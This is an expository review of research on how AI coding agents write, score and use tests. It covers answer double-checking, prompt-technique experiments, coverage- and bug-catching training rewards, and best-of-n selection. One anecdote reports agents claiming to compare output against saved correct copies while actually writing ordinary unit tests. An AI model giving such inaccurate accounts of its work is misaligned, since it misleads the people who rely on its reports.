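One way to catch a wrong expected answer is to work it out twice. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MineValiCoder*, use the example of a function `square(x)` and a generated test that says `square(4) == 6`. A model that tries to satisfy this test might return `x + 2`. MineValiCoder uses three steps to prevent this:

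1. A small model writes eight sets of tests from the task description. For each test, it then sees the input without the expected answer and works out the answer again. The system drops the test if the two answers differ.
2. Eight separate attempts at the program each use one set of tests. The system accepts a repair only if it fixes a failing test without breaking one that already passes. After several unsuccessful repairs, it gives up on that test, which limits the damage a wrong test can do.
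3. The system runs all eight programs on all the tests and scores both. Programs gain from passing high-scoring tests, and tests gain when high-scoring programs pass them.

The third step works roughly like this for three programs and three tests of `square`:

| Program | `square(0) == 0` | `square(3) == 9` | `square(4) == 6` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x * x` | pass | pass | fail |
| `x ** 2` | pass | pass | fail |
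| `x + 2` | fail | fail | pass |

Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's new score is the sum of the scores of the tests it passes, and a test's new score is the sum of the scores of the programs that pass it. After one round, the two correct programs and the two correct tests have 2 points each, and the wrong program and wrong test have 1 each. After a second round, the scores are 4 and 1. The real formula changes the scores more gradually and keeps their total constant. Before choosing the top program, the system also discards any program that fails a test with a higher score than one it passes. Other methods for choosing among several solutions also rely on generated tests.

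Working out each answer twice made the tests more reliable. The share of tests that a correct program would pass rose from 80.7% to 93.3% on the HumanEval benchmark, and from 72.9% to 84.1% on APPS, which includes harder competition problems. About one in six APPS tests was still wrong.

When GPT-4 wrote the programs, the full system solved 96.3% of HumanEval tasks. A single direct attempt solved 80.1%, and the system without the check in the first step solved 90.9%. On 150 APPS problems, the full system solved 64.0% and the best rival method solved 51.3%. The lead was much smaller on 150 LiveCodeBench problems, at 51.3% against 48.0%, a difference of five problems. GPT-4 is an old model with more room for improvement than current ones, but three small open models also improved on every benchmark.

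These checks work best against random slips, which are unlikely to occur in the same way twice. They don't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. If the model always reverses the terminal's two bytes, it will get 513 both times, and a correct program will score low because its output differs from the majority.

### How far these results reach

Most of these experiments use short Python functions or puzzles, and all of them have a reference solution or established tests that define the right answer. RepoEval is closer to ordinary work because its functions belong to real projects, but the agent still writes only one function within an existing design. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried six tasks in which a program has to keep track of earlier operations, such as a bank account that must reject overdrafts. Detection on these tasks rose from 83% to 100% with the rules. None of the studies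 measured whether the resulting code had less duplication or was easier to change.

Larger systems sometimes have a manual that can supply the expected answers. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) used models to write tests that check a documented rule on many random inputs. According to the manual of the database ArangoDB, its `SUBSTITUTE` function replaces every occurrence of one text with another. A generated test compared its results with those of Python's replacement function and showed that ArangoDB returned nothing, with a warning, instead of an empty text. The developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. The same approach found a crash in the C compiler Clang. So taking expected answers from an outside source isn't limited to small exercises, although these were mature products with detailed documentation.

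A new product usually has no such manual. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that static analyzers, fuzzers and proof checkers can judge a program independently of what a model expects, but none of them can check whether the specification itself is right. This may leave people little to write. For the eight tasks in their first experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would have to add or correct only five of the 38 rules after a model had drafted the rest. It is harder to notice which five need attention and to decide what the program should do in each case.

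## Getting agents to test well: instructions and training

When an agent writes its own tests, it may test only easy cases or get the expected answers wrong. The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to test more or to use a better method. Another is to train the model to test well, which takes more work.

### Telling agents to write more or fewer tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, gave six models the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent program was a minimal one that works only through the command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases, but nothing forces the agent to do so. The researchers counted the tasks on which each model wrote at least one new test file:

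| Model | Issues resolved | Tasks with a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 89.2% |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file on only three tasks and still came within 2.6 points of the best model. The three models that wrote tests most often resolved the fewest issues, but they may just be weaker models. It is fairer to compare the tasks each model resolved with the tasks the same model didn't, and those differences were mostly small. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote tests on 84.4% of the tasks it resolved and 78.9% of those it didn't. Agents ran their tests more often on the tasks they failed, probably because hard tasks involve more trial and error.

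Many of these files were closer to debugging scripts than to tests. On the tasks it resolved, Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 25 statements that print a value and about five that check one. Printing a value helps only if the model notices that the value is wrong, and a print statement won't fail if a later change breaks the code.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file, and told two others, which usually wrote tests, not to write any:

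| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which the model complied by changing its behaviour | Issues resolved: before | Issues resolved: after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 322 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 185 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 376 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

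GPT-5.2 resolved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved before. None of the four changes in success is statistically significant. However, both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse, with 22 fewer successes out of 617 between them, so their tests may have helped a little. The tests also used many tokens, since Kimi's input tokens fell by almost half under the new prompt.

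The researchers looked for issues where tests might matter and found eight that one model resolved only after it was told to write tests and another failed after it was told not to. Most were small bugs with clear steps to reproduce them and a precise expected result. It is plausible that tests help with such bugs, but the evidence is weak because about five such overlaps would occur by chance, and more if some issues are borderline for every model.

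The study covers only new files with names that mark them as tests. An agent could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code with a one-off command. Some models may also remember fixes from SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI found, in which case writing a test would help them little. The benchmark also gives no credit for a good regression test that stays in the project, although a maintainer might value it.

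### Property-based testing, fuzzing and mutation testing

Writing more tests may do little if they are the wrong kind. Each of the shop's tests has one input and one expected answer. A property-based test instead states a rule and tries it on many generated inputs. For the shop, the rule could be that delivery is free on any order of 50 or more:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    price = random.randint(1, 100)
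    if price >= 50:
        assert total([price]) == price
```

The long version of `total` uses `>` instead of `>=`, so it fails when the random price is exactly 50. In 1,000 tries this will almost certainly happen, even if the programmer never thought of that case.

How well the method works depends on how the test picks its inputs. If the shop priced its goods to the cent, there would be 10,000 possible prices up to 100, and 1,000 random ones would have only about a 10% chance of including 50.00. A good tester would generate more prices near the limit. Property-based testing libraries, such as QuickCheck and Hypothesis, also simplify failing inputs, which is called shrinking. If the basket `[17, 21, 12]` failed, the library might reduce it to `[50]`, which makes the bug much easier to see.

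Fuzzing, which Stenström's agents used on their HTML parser, also uses random inputs but often checks only for crashes. Such a fuzzer wouldn't detect that a customer had paid 5 too much.

Mutation testing evaluates the tests themselves by running them on mutants, the deliberately faulty copies that SWE-ABS also uses. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Here are five mutants of the short version of `total`, with the shop's three original tests and then with `total([50]) == 50` added:

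| Change to the code | Three tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | missed | caught |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 51` | missed | caught |
| The charge of 5 becomes 6 | caught | caught |
| The charge of 0 becomes 1 | caught | caught |
| `goods + delivery` becomes `goods - delivery` | caught | caught |
| **Mutation score** | **60%** | **100%** |

Line coverage is 100% in both columns, so only the mutation score shows that the fourth test adds anything.

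### Naming a technique in the prompt

In September 2026, a programmer who favours randomised testing published an experiment on whether agents do better when told to use a particular testing technique. The agents had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust from the format's public specification. One of the 26 prompt versions added no instruction about testing, and others named a technique or tool, such as TDD, fuzzing or QuickCheck. Four further conditions gave the agent a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can open when the file seems relevant.

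Each condition had about 160 runs of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, half at medium reasoning effort and half at a much higher setting. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

No condition did far better than the rest. The plain prompt finished well above average and did better than test-driven development (TDD), which also did poorly in another trial, on the email protocol IMAP.

The TDD instruction did change how the agents worked. They wrote about twice as many tests. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they had written much of the program, which never happened with the plain prompt. Very few followed Beck's short cycle of one small test at a time.

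The additional tests ranged from trivial checks to end-to-end tests, but they often missed the hard cases. For example, Zstd can divide compressed data into four streams, with a small table showing where each one begins. Agents with the TDD instruction generally wrote more tests of this feature, but their programs were more likely to handle it incorrectly. Some tests used four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still produce the right output. The card terminal test `read_amount([1, 1])` had the same weakness.

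It isn't clear why TDD led to easier tests. Another programmer suggested that people who write tests first don't yet know which parts of the code will be difficult. That may be part of the reason, but agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving that code meets a specification, also tested with identical streams, though they weren't told to write tests first.

With most of the other instructions, the agents barely used the technique:

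| Instruction | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|
| QuickCheck | Wrote ordinary tests and a few simple properties; 63 of 160 runs checked only one property |
| Fuzzing | Fed in random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid |
| Mutation testing | Wrote ordinary tests and made few or no mutants |
| Differential testing, which compares independent versions of a program | Wrote the same logic twice, with the same bug |
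| Verus | Proved simple facts about parts of the task that rarely had bugs |
| Rust's built-in test framework | Wrote more ordinary tests, with no gain in correctness |

In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent used the technique well, generating random inputs with a valid structure, and about half of those runs found real bugs. The experiment therefore mainly shows that this model seldom used these techniques properly when the prompt only named them. It provides little evidence about how good the techniques are.

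The experimenter also wrote his own skill in about two minutes. It tells the agent, before coding, to list the places where subtle bugs are likely. For each place, the agent should find an input on which the correct reading of the specification and a plausible wrong reading give different results. The skill also recommends testing random inputs that reach interesting parts of the code and rechecking risky results in a fresh session.

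This skill had the highest score, but agents followed only some of it. They almost never started a fresh session. In one run, the agent identified bit order as a risk, then tested it with data that reads the same in both directions, so its program passed even though it had the order backwards.

#### How much the ranking means

The experimenter warns against reading much into how the conditions ranked. The prompt "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than the plain prompt, although the agents behaved the same way with both. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size. If 30 conditions all had a true success rate of 50%, the highest-scoring one would typically reach about 58% after 160 runs each.

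A popular skill that recommends TDD scored about the same overall as the plain prompt, but agents didn't always use it. They never opened the skill in seven runs and opened it late in nine, and all 16 of those runs succeeded. The runs that relied on the skill did worse than average. This doesn't prove that the skill did harm, because agents may have skipped it in runs that were already going well.

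A skill can also cost money without improving the result. The official skill for Hegel, a property-based testing library, raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at high effort, while correctness was slightly lower than with only an instruction to use Hegel. The agents kept rereading long instructions and wrote more tests of things that were already likely to work.

### When test-first instructions help

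Other studies have found benefits from starting with tests, but their agents often received more than an instruction to do so. Mathews and Nagappan gave GPT-4 Turbo human-written tests, and Haeri and Ghelichi's largest gains came from written rules about unusual cases. An agent that is only told to use TDD gets no new information about the task.

Without extra information, the gains are much smaller. In TDD-Agent's experiments, writing tests first added less than 3 percentage points in a single attempt. Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a difference that small. In the trial by Alonso and colleagues, TDD instructions alone did not change the number of issues resolved.

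The usefulness of TDD also depends on the task. If a task description doesn't say what should happen in an unusual case, thinking about tests may lead the model to notice the gap before it writes any code. Zstd's specification already covers such cases. The agents working from it had to read it correctly and choose inputs that would expose a misreading, and TDD includes no guidance on how to do either.

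Telling an agent which inputs to try seems to help more than naming a method. In Haeri and Ghelichi's first experiment, asking the tester for invalid inputs and edge cases helped it catch many more faulty programs. The two-minute skill for Zstd, which came first, contained similar advice. The evidence is thin, since Haeri and Ghelichi used eight small tasks and the skill's result may have been luck.

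Instructions may also work better after someone has looked at the agent's first tests. The Zstd experimenter says adding a few sentences of instruction at that point is often enough to get reasonable tests. He describes a colleague whose agents claimed to be comparing the program's output with saved copies of correct output, but were writing ordinary unit tests. On a different project, the colleague got good end-to-end tests by moving the tests into a separate package and telling agents to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface. These anecdotes suggest that agents are better at extending a good test set-up than at designing one.

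### How to score a test

Training could make good testing a habit, so that users don't have to explain it in every prompt. This requires a way to score tests automatically. The most direct way is to count a test as useful if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one, which is the rule for SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests.

FrontierCode applies the first half of this rule to the tests that agents submit with their patches. The grading program runs those tests on the original code, where they must fail, a check that Lu and colleagues call "reverse-classical". For the shop's delivery bug, `total([50]) == 50` meets this requirement, but `total([60]) == 60` doesn't, because the original code already gets that order right.

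Checking that a test fails before the code change takes little compute and doesn't need a language model to judge the test, but a test that always fails would pass this check. Also requiring the test to pass after the change excludes such tests, though some weak ones remain. For example, if the task is to add a function for refunds, a test that only imports the function fails before the function exists and passes afterwards, even if every refund is wrong.

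A high mutation score is harder to achieve because the tests have to catch many different errors. Measuring it takes more computation, since the tests must run on every mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can catch them.

Counting checks or measuring coverage is simpler but less informative. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by agents and by people in TypeScript projects. The agents' tests had a median of two checks each, and the human tests had a median of one. In the three projects where the researchers could measure coverage, the agents' tests raised it roughly as much as human tests did. The researchers leave it to future work to use mutation testing to find out whether the additional checks catch more faults.

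### Rewarding tests for coverage

Some training methods use coverage anyway. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a very small Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write unit tests for a given program. The programs in its training data were correct, so a failing test meant that the test was wrong. The basic reward, apart from a bonus or penalty for format, was:

| Result of running the tests | Reward |
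|---|---|
| The tests crash | −2 |
| An expected answer is wrong | −1.5 |
| All the tests pass | Share of the program's branches that they run, from 0 to 1 |

With this reward, the model mostly tested ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases. Shi and colleagues therefore increased the value of the last few branches:

```text
coverage reward = (e^(α × coverage) − 1) / (e^α − 1)
```

α controls how steep the curve is. With α = 3, for example, 50% coverage earns a reward of 0.18, 90% earns 0.73 and 100% earns 1. Going from 90% to 100% coverage therefore adds 0.27, compared with 0.10 under the basic reward. Another adjustment gives more credit for tests of complicated programs and reduces the penalty for failing on them.

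Training made the tests much more accurate. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, the share of tests that passed rose from 40.3% to 83.7%, and branch coverage rose from 90.1% to 97.4%.

Shi and colleagues also used the tests to choose among several programs written by GPT-4o-mini, which shows the effect on the final code:

| Benchmark | Random choice | Chosen with the untrained model's tests | Chosen with the trained model's tests |
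|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 83.0% | 87.1% |
| MBPP+ | 71.3% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.9% | 37.2% | 39.3% |

Training improved results by 2 to 4 points. The small model's tests also did slightly better here than those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training.

However, the reward never requires a test to catch a faulty program. The shop's three original tests pass on the short version of `total` and run both of its branches, so they would earn the full coverage reward despite missing the error at exactly 50. The reward may also discourage thorough checking. On MBPP+, the trained model wrote about three checks per problem, half as many as GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues suggest that it avoids unnecessary checks because each one adds a risk of failure. In future work, they propose using mutated code to help the tests better distinguish correct programs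 from faulty ones.

### Training a coder and a tester together

A model's own failed attempts can serve as the faulty programs. CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has one model write several solutions and tests for each task, then runs every test on every solution. Trusted tests in the training data determine each solution's reward and whether it counts as correct.

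A generated test earns its reward as follows:

```text
bonus  = number of wrong solutions, if the test accepts every correct one
         0, if it rejects a correct one
reward = bonus − number of wrong solutions that the test accepts
```

Suppose that three of eight solutions to the shop task are correct and five are wrong:

| Generated test | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Reward |
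|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Accepts everything | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Wrong expected answer | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

This resembles mutation testing, except that the errors are a model's real mistakes, so they should be more realistic than random changes to the code. As the model improves at coding, its mistakes become subtler, and the tests must improve to catch them. But if all eight solutions are correct, every test earns 0 and the model learns nothing about testing from that task.

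The trusted tests keep the model from being rewarded for a mistake that appears in both its solutions and its own tests, such as reversing the card terminal's two bytes. CURE therefore needs reliable tests but no correct program to start from.

*RM -RF* (2026), a paper on predicting test results without running the tests, summarises findings from this and similar methods. It reports that CURE's models did notably better than coding models of similar size. It also describes UTRL, which trains two models against each other. The first learns to write tests that catch bugs in the second's code, and the second learns to write code that passes. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, but that comparison doesn't show how much the final programs improved.

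### Rewarding an agent's testing habits

An agent working on a real project has to decide when to test and what to do when a test fails. The training framework *Orchard* rewards these decisions using a rubric that puts 85% of its weight on how well the agent checked its own work. The most heavily weighted item is whether the agent's tests reproduce the behaviour described in the issue.

The grading model receives the agent's commands, a shortened version of their output and the final patch. For some criteria it also receives the human fix and the names of the official tests that the fix should make pass. It is instructed to use these to judge whether the agent's tests are relevant, not to require the same fix. It shouldn't deduct points just because an error message appears, since agents run into many harmless errors while exploring a project. It should deduct points if the agent ignores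 a failure or submits the patch despite it.

The rubric had little effect on the number of resolved issues. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters resolved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning. It reached 69.1% with a reward for passing the hidden tests, and 69.7% with the rubric. The 0.6-point difference is three issues out of 500, well within the range of chance.

The framework's developers conclude that the rubric also improved the agent's testing, but their evidence is the same rubric score they used as the reward. The mutation score of the agent's tests would be a more independent measure. The small gain in resolved issues and the results of Chen and colleagues together suggest that better testing habits add little on a benchmark where models already fix most issues. Such habits might matter more on longer projects, where an agent builds on its own earlier code.

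### Training models to write randomised tests

The Zstd experimenter objects that most research of this kind trains models to write conventional unit tests. He thinks the people who care most about correctness, in several separate fields, have largely settled on randomised methods instead. If so, training models on small fixed tests would reinforce a habit that already makes agents poor testers. He adds that training tasks for better methods seem no harder to build than the ones that have made agents good at speeding up code. He cites how badly current agents use these methods as evidence that the large companies haven't done this seriously, which is suggestive but indirect.

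Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 system for fuzzing JavaScript interpreters, which uses reinforcement learning guided by coverage to train a model that alters the inputs. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to property-based testing. It trains models to write a test harness, meaning a program that generates inputs and checks the results. To test a sorting program, for instance, the harness might generate random lists and check that each result is in order and contains the original numbers, so the model doesn't have to work out the sorted list itself. For other tasks, the harness can compare the results with those of a simple, slow solution.

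The training data consisted of 12,043 examples, each with a programming puzzle, a correct program and a faulty one. The faulty programs came from small language models and passed the examples in the puzzle's description, so their bugs weren't obvious. After learning from successful harnesses by a larger model, the small model trained by reinforcement learning with this reward:

| Result | Reward |
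|---|---|
| The correct program passes and the faulty one fails | 1 |
| An input makes the two programs give different answers, but the harness judges one of them wrongly | 0.1 |
| Anything else, including invalid inputs | 0 |

The small reward in the middle row encourages the model to find revealing inputs even before it can check the answers reliably.

Liu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model in the same way to write ordinary tests with fixed inputs and answers. These are the shares of attempts that correctly exposed a bug:

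| Model and kind of test | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, untrained, fixed tests | 49.3% | 54.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained, harness | 68.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation, fixed tests | 44.6% | 42.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation, harness | 62.9% | 42.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning, fixed tests | 72.7% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
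| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning, harness | 74.1% | 69.9% | 74.4% |

Asking the untrained 32B model for a harness helped a lot on MBPP+ but made the results clearly worse on Codeforces contest problems, where a third of its harnesses rejected the correct program or gave it invalid inputs. This fits the Zstd experiment, in which naming a better technique didn't help a model that couldn't use it well. After reinforcement learning, the much smaller model did better with harnesses on all three benchmarks.

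The results only partly support the objection. Harnesses beat fixed tests by 1.4 to 4.8 points after the same training, while reinforcement learning improved both kinds of test by 11 to 28 points. On these problems, rewarding tests for catching real bugs mattered much more than whether the inputs were random. Randomised tests could have a larger advantage on programs like Zstd, which have far more combinations of features to try, but these experiments don't cover such programs.

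Using the trained tester's harnesses to pick the best of eight programs by Qwen3 32B also raised the success rate on LiveCodeBench from 63.5% to 69.5%. The tester was only checking another model's short programs, so this result doesn't show whether an agent trained this way would write better code itself, or test a large project any better than GPT-5.6 Sol tested Zstd.

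## Drawing several solutions and choosing one

In best-of-n, a model attempts the same task n times, each time from scratch, and a ranking rule determines which solution to keep. HarnessLLM's trained tester raised another model's success rate this way, by picking the best of eight programs.

Best-of-n is also the fair comparison for any method that makes extra model calls. Suppose an agent writes a program, criticises it, revises it and checks it again, using four calls. If the result beats a single attempt, the criticism may have helped, or four calls may be better than one. Comparing the result with the best of four separate attempts can distinguish between these explanations.

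### The limit that weak tests impose

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 0.3 chance of being right. The chance that eight attempts are all wrong is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so at least one is right 94% of the time. But the ranking rule still has to find it. Suppose the tests accept every right solution and 20% of the wrong ones:

```text
right and accepted = 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30
wrong and accepted = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
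chance that an accepted solution is right = 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68
```

A randomly chosen passing solution is therefore right only 68% of the time, however many there are to choose from:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% |
| 8 | 94% | 68% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 68% |

Going from eight attempts to sixteen adds almost nothing. Better tests would help much more, raising the limit to 90% if they accepted only 5% of wrong solutions.

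Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They selected programs with a benchmark's original tests and then checked them with a much larger set. Weaker models produced more false passes, and some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When a false pass was counted as four times as bad as a correct solution was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment. The programs that passed falsely also followed instructions about naming, comments and length less closely than the correct ones did, so weak tests can let through code that is both wrong and sloppy.

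The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, extra attempts solve no more tasks. Real models fall between these two cases.

### Choosing with tests, models and rubrics

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared several ways of choosing among five solutions to LiveCodeBench puzzles by a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model:

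| How the solution was chosen | Right |
|---|---|
| The first one | 72.3% |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% |
| Judgement of a model from the same family | 75.8% |
| The puzzle's public tests | 80.5% |
| Perfect choice | 84.1% |

The public tests classified 93% of the programs correctly, and the model-written tests only 53%. However, selecting with the model-written tests replaced a correct first solution with a wrong one in only 2 of 2,089 cases, while selecting with the judging model did so in 98.

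On real projects, rubrics can be better than generated tests for choosing between solutions. *Agentic Rubrics* had Qwen3-Coder write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Picking a patch at random resolved 39.6% of the issues, picking with model-written tests resolved 49.0%, and picking with rubrics resolved 54.2%. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have resolved 65.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and rubrics after exploring the project, and GPT-5 graded the patches against the rubrics, so some of the gain over random picking comes from using stronger models.

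Some rubric complaints are not useful. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, GPT-5 classified 54% of the complaints as worthwhile when a patch passed the hidden tests but got a low rubric score. Many of the others required one particular fix or repeated another criterion.

A model can also learn to predict test results without running the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) used such a model to choose among eight patches, which raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. However, *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a substantial gap between the chosen patch and the best available one, even when trained rankers choose among 32 attempts.

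### Why graded test scores work better

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) is a mathematical study of using tests to choose among finished programs and to repair a program over several rounds.

A model can choose among programs by writing several test suites and running every program on all of them. Suppose each suite has ten tests, one with a wrong expected answer. A correct program passes nine tests in every suite, and a faulty one passes four. A pass-or-fail score, which counts only the suites a program passes completely, gives both programs 0. A graded score, the average share of tests passed, gives them 0.9 and 0.4.

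The proof concerns a related measure, how often two programs get the same test results. It compares scores by their signal-to-noise ratio, the square of a score's average divided by its variance. With m test suites, the graded score's ratio is at least m² times as high. For example, take ten suites of one test each, and two programs that agree on any given test with a probability of 0.8:

```text
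graded (share of tests with the same result)  = 10 × 0.8 / 0.2        = 40
pass-or-fail (1 only if all results match)    = 0.8¹⁰ / (1 − 0.8¹⁰)   = 0.12
```

The graded score's ratio is over 300 times as high, well above the guaranteed factor of 100. A single disagreement reduces the pass-or-fail score to 0, so it is usually 0 even for very similar programs.

In the experiments, choosing by graded score usually gave better programs. On a set of quantum-programming tasks, a program picked at random from ten written by GPT-OSS-120B was right 42.0% of the time. Choosing by pass-or-fail score raised this to 48.5%, and choosing by graded score raised it to 54.1%.

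Scoring programs by the share of tests they pass can help a system choose among them, even though rewarding that share helps little in training. When choosing, the system relies on the model's own unreliable tests, and a partial score only affects which finished program it keeps. Training usually uses trusted tests, and rewarding a partial score reinforces partly correct attempts.

### Repeated repair and ambiguous requirements

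Menet and colleagues compare repeated repair to Thompson sampling, a strategy for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. Each time, the player picks a machine with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best one. A language model's training data include many failed attempts followed by a working solution. When its prompt contains failed attempts, its next program is therefore roughly a random draw from the solutions that could still be right. The researchers call this a stylised description of how models behave. It leads to a limit on the total shortfall from a perfect solution over T rounds:

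```text
total shortfall ≤ β × √(T × Γ) + T × Δ
```

Γ stands for the uncertainty that running code can remove, such as how a library behaves, and β depends on the number of possible solutions. Δ is the loss from an ambiguous task description. Dividing by T gives the average shortfall per round:

```text
average shortfall ≤ β × √(Γ / T) + Δ
```

Once Γ has stopped growing, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term but doesn't change Δ. In the shop example, an agent can run `total([])` any number of times without learning whether the owner wants an empty basket to cost 0 or 5.

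To estimate Δ, the researchers compared repair guided by the model's own tests with repair guided by the benchmark's tests. These are the success rates for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with best-of-ten for comparison:

| Benchmark | Random attempt | Best of ten, own tests | Ten rounds of repair, own tests | Ten rounds of repair, benchmark's tests | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.4% | 35.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% | 30.7 points |
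| Quantum programming | 52.7% | 63.2% | 56.2% | 72.3% | 16.1 points |
| LeetCode puzzles | 18.6% | 25.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions include example inputs and answers, while the others mostly don't. When the quantum tasks included a description of the tests, with examples, the gain from repair rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

However, the estimate also depends on how well a model writes tests. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 worked from the same descriptions but gained almost nothing from their own tests, which were much worse than Qwen3's. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate for MiniMax-M2.7 was only 5.3 points. The researchers think this is because issue reports contain many clues about the intended fix, but the estimate would also be small if the model remembered the fix.

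An agent could use the same idea to decide when to ask for help. If its latest programs still behave differently after many rounds, the description probably allows several readings. On the first two benchmarks, an estimate based on such disagreements came within five points of Δ without using the benchmarks' tests.

The table also shows that best-of-ten beat repair on two of the three benchmarks, but not on the LeetCode puzzles. There, even a perfect choice among ten separate attempts would have been right only 28.6% of the time, far below repair. The model probably made the same mistakes in each attempt, and running the code exposed them.

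Both methods take a lot of computation. Ten programs and ten test suites make 100 combinations to run per task. On the quantum tasks, running them took 21.5 hours, compared with 12.7 hours to generate the code and tests. Repair needs fewer runs, but the model has to reread a growing history. In the Qwen3 experiments, it processed 119 million tokens, of which only 17 million were new output.

### Comparing quality techniques at equal budgets

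Tests can't identify the tidiest of several working programs, so Kadam used a ranker that discards solutions that fail the public examples in the task description and ranks the rest by fewest analyzer findings, weighted by importance. Best-of-n with this ranker was one of ten techniques tested on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and the two Gemma 4 models described earlier. Each technique had budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 model calls per task, including calls for criticism or review. Techniques that need only one call used the rest of the budget to draw more solutions, which the same ranker sorted.

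Three of the ten techniques were the forms of training already described for the Gemma models. The table shows the other seven at four calls, with a single attempt for comparison. The first figure in each cell is for Opus 5.5 and the second for gpt-oss:

| Technique | What it adds | Analyzer issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Model's grade, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Nothing | 21.4 / 29.2 | 7.7 / 10.7 | 4.30 / 3.55 |
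| Quality instruction | A request for the desired quality | 20.0 / 27.1 | 7.5 / 10.3 | 4.42 / 3.73 |
| Planning | An outline before the code | 18.7 / 27.0 | 7.3 / 10.0 | 4.59 / 4.01 |
| Retrieval | Style rules and secure examples | 17.3 / 22.4 | 7.7 / 9.7 | 4.52 / 3.83 |
| Self-Refine | The model's criticism of its own code | 20.5 / 26.7 | 7.5 / 9.7 | 4.31 / 3.98 |
| Reviewer | Criticism from a separate reviewing role | 17.8 / 25.8 | 7.0 / 9.3 | 4.47 / 4.11 |
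| Analyzer loop | Rounds of fixing analyzer findings | 7.8 / 11.3 | 7.8 / 9.8 | 4.53 / 3.75 |
| Best of four | The ranker alone | 15.3 / 21.8 | 7.3 / 10.4 | 4.73 / 3.92 |

Every technique produced fewer issues than a single attempt, but only the analyzer loop produced fewer than best-of-four. Because the issue count isn't independent of the ranker, Kadam relied mainly on complexity, the model's grade and two tests of whether code both works and is secure. These four measures on four models gave 16 comparisons per technique. Quality instructions, planning, retrieval, Self-Refine and the reviewer each clearly beat best-of-four in at most three comparisons and clearly lost in four to nine. On gpt-oss, planning and the reviewer produced less complex code with higher grades than best-of-four. People rated every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-four, which is within the margin of error.

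#### Quality prompts

With a single call, the quality instruction and planning each raised the issue count on all four models, the instruction by 4.0 to 7.1 issues per 1,000 lines. Neither changed complexity or the model's grade much. The apparent gains at four calls therefore came from the ranker.

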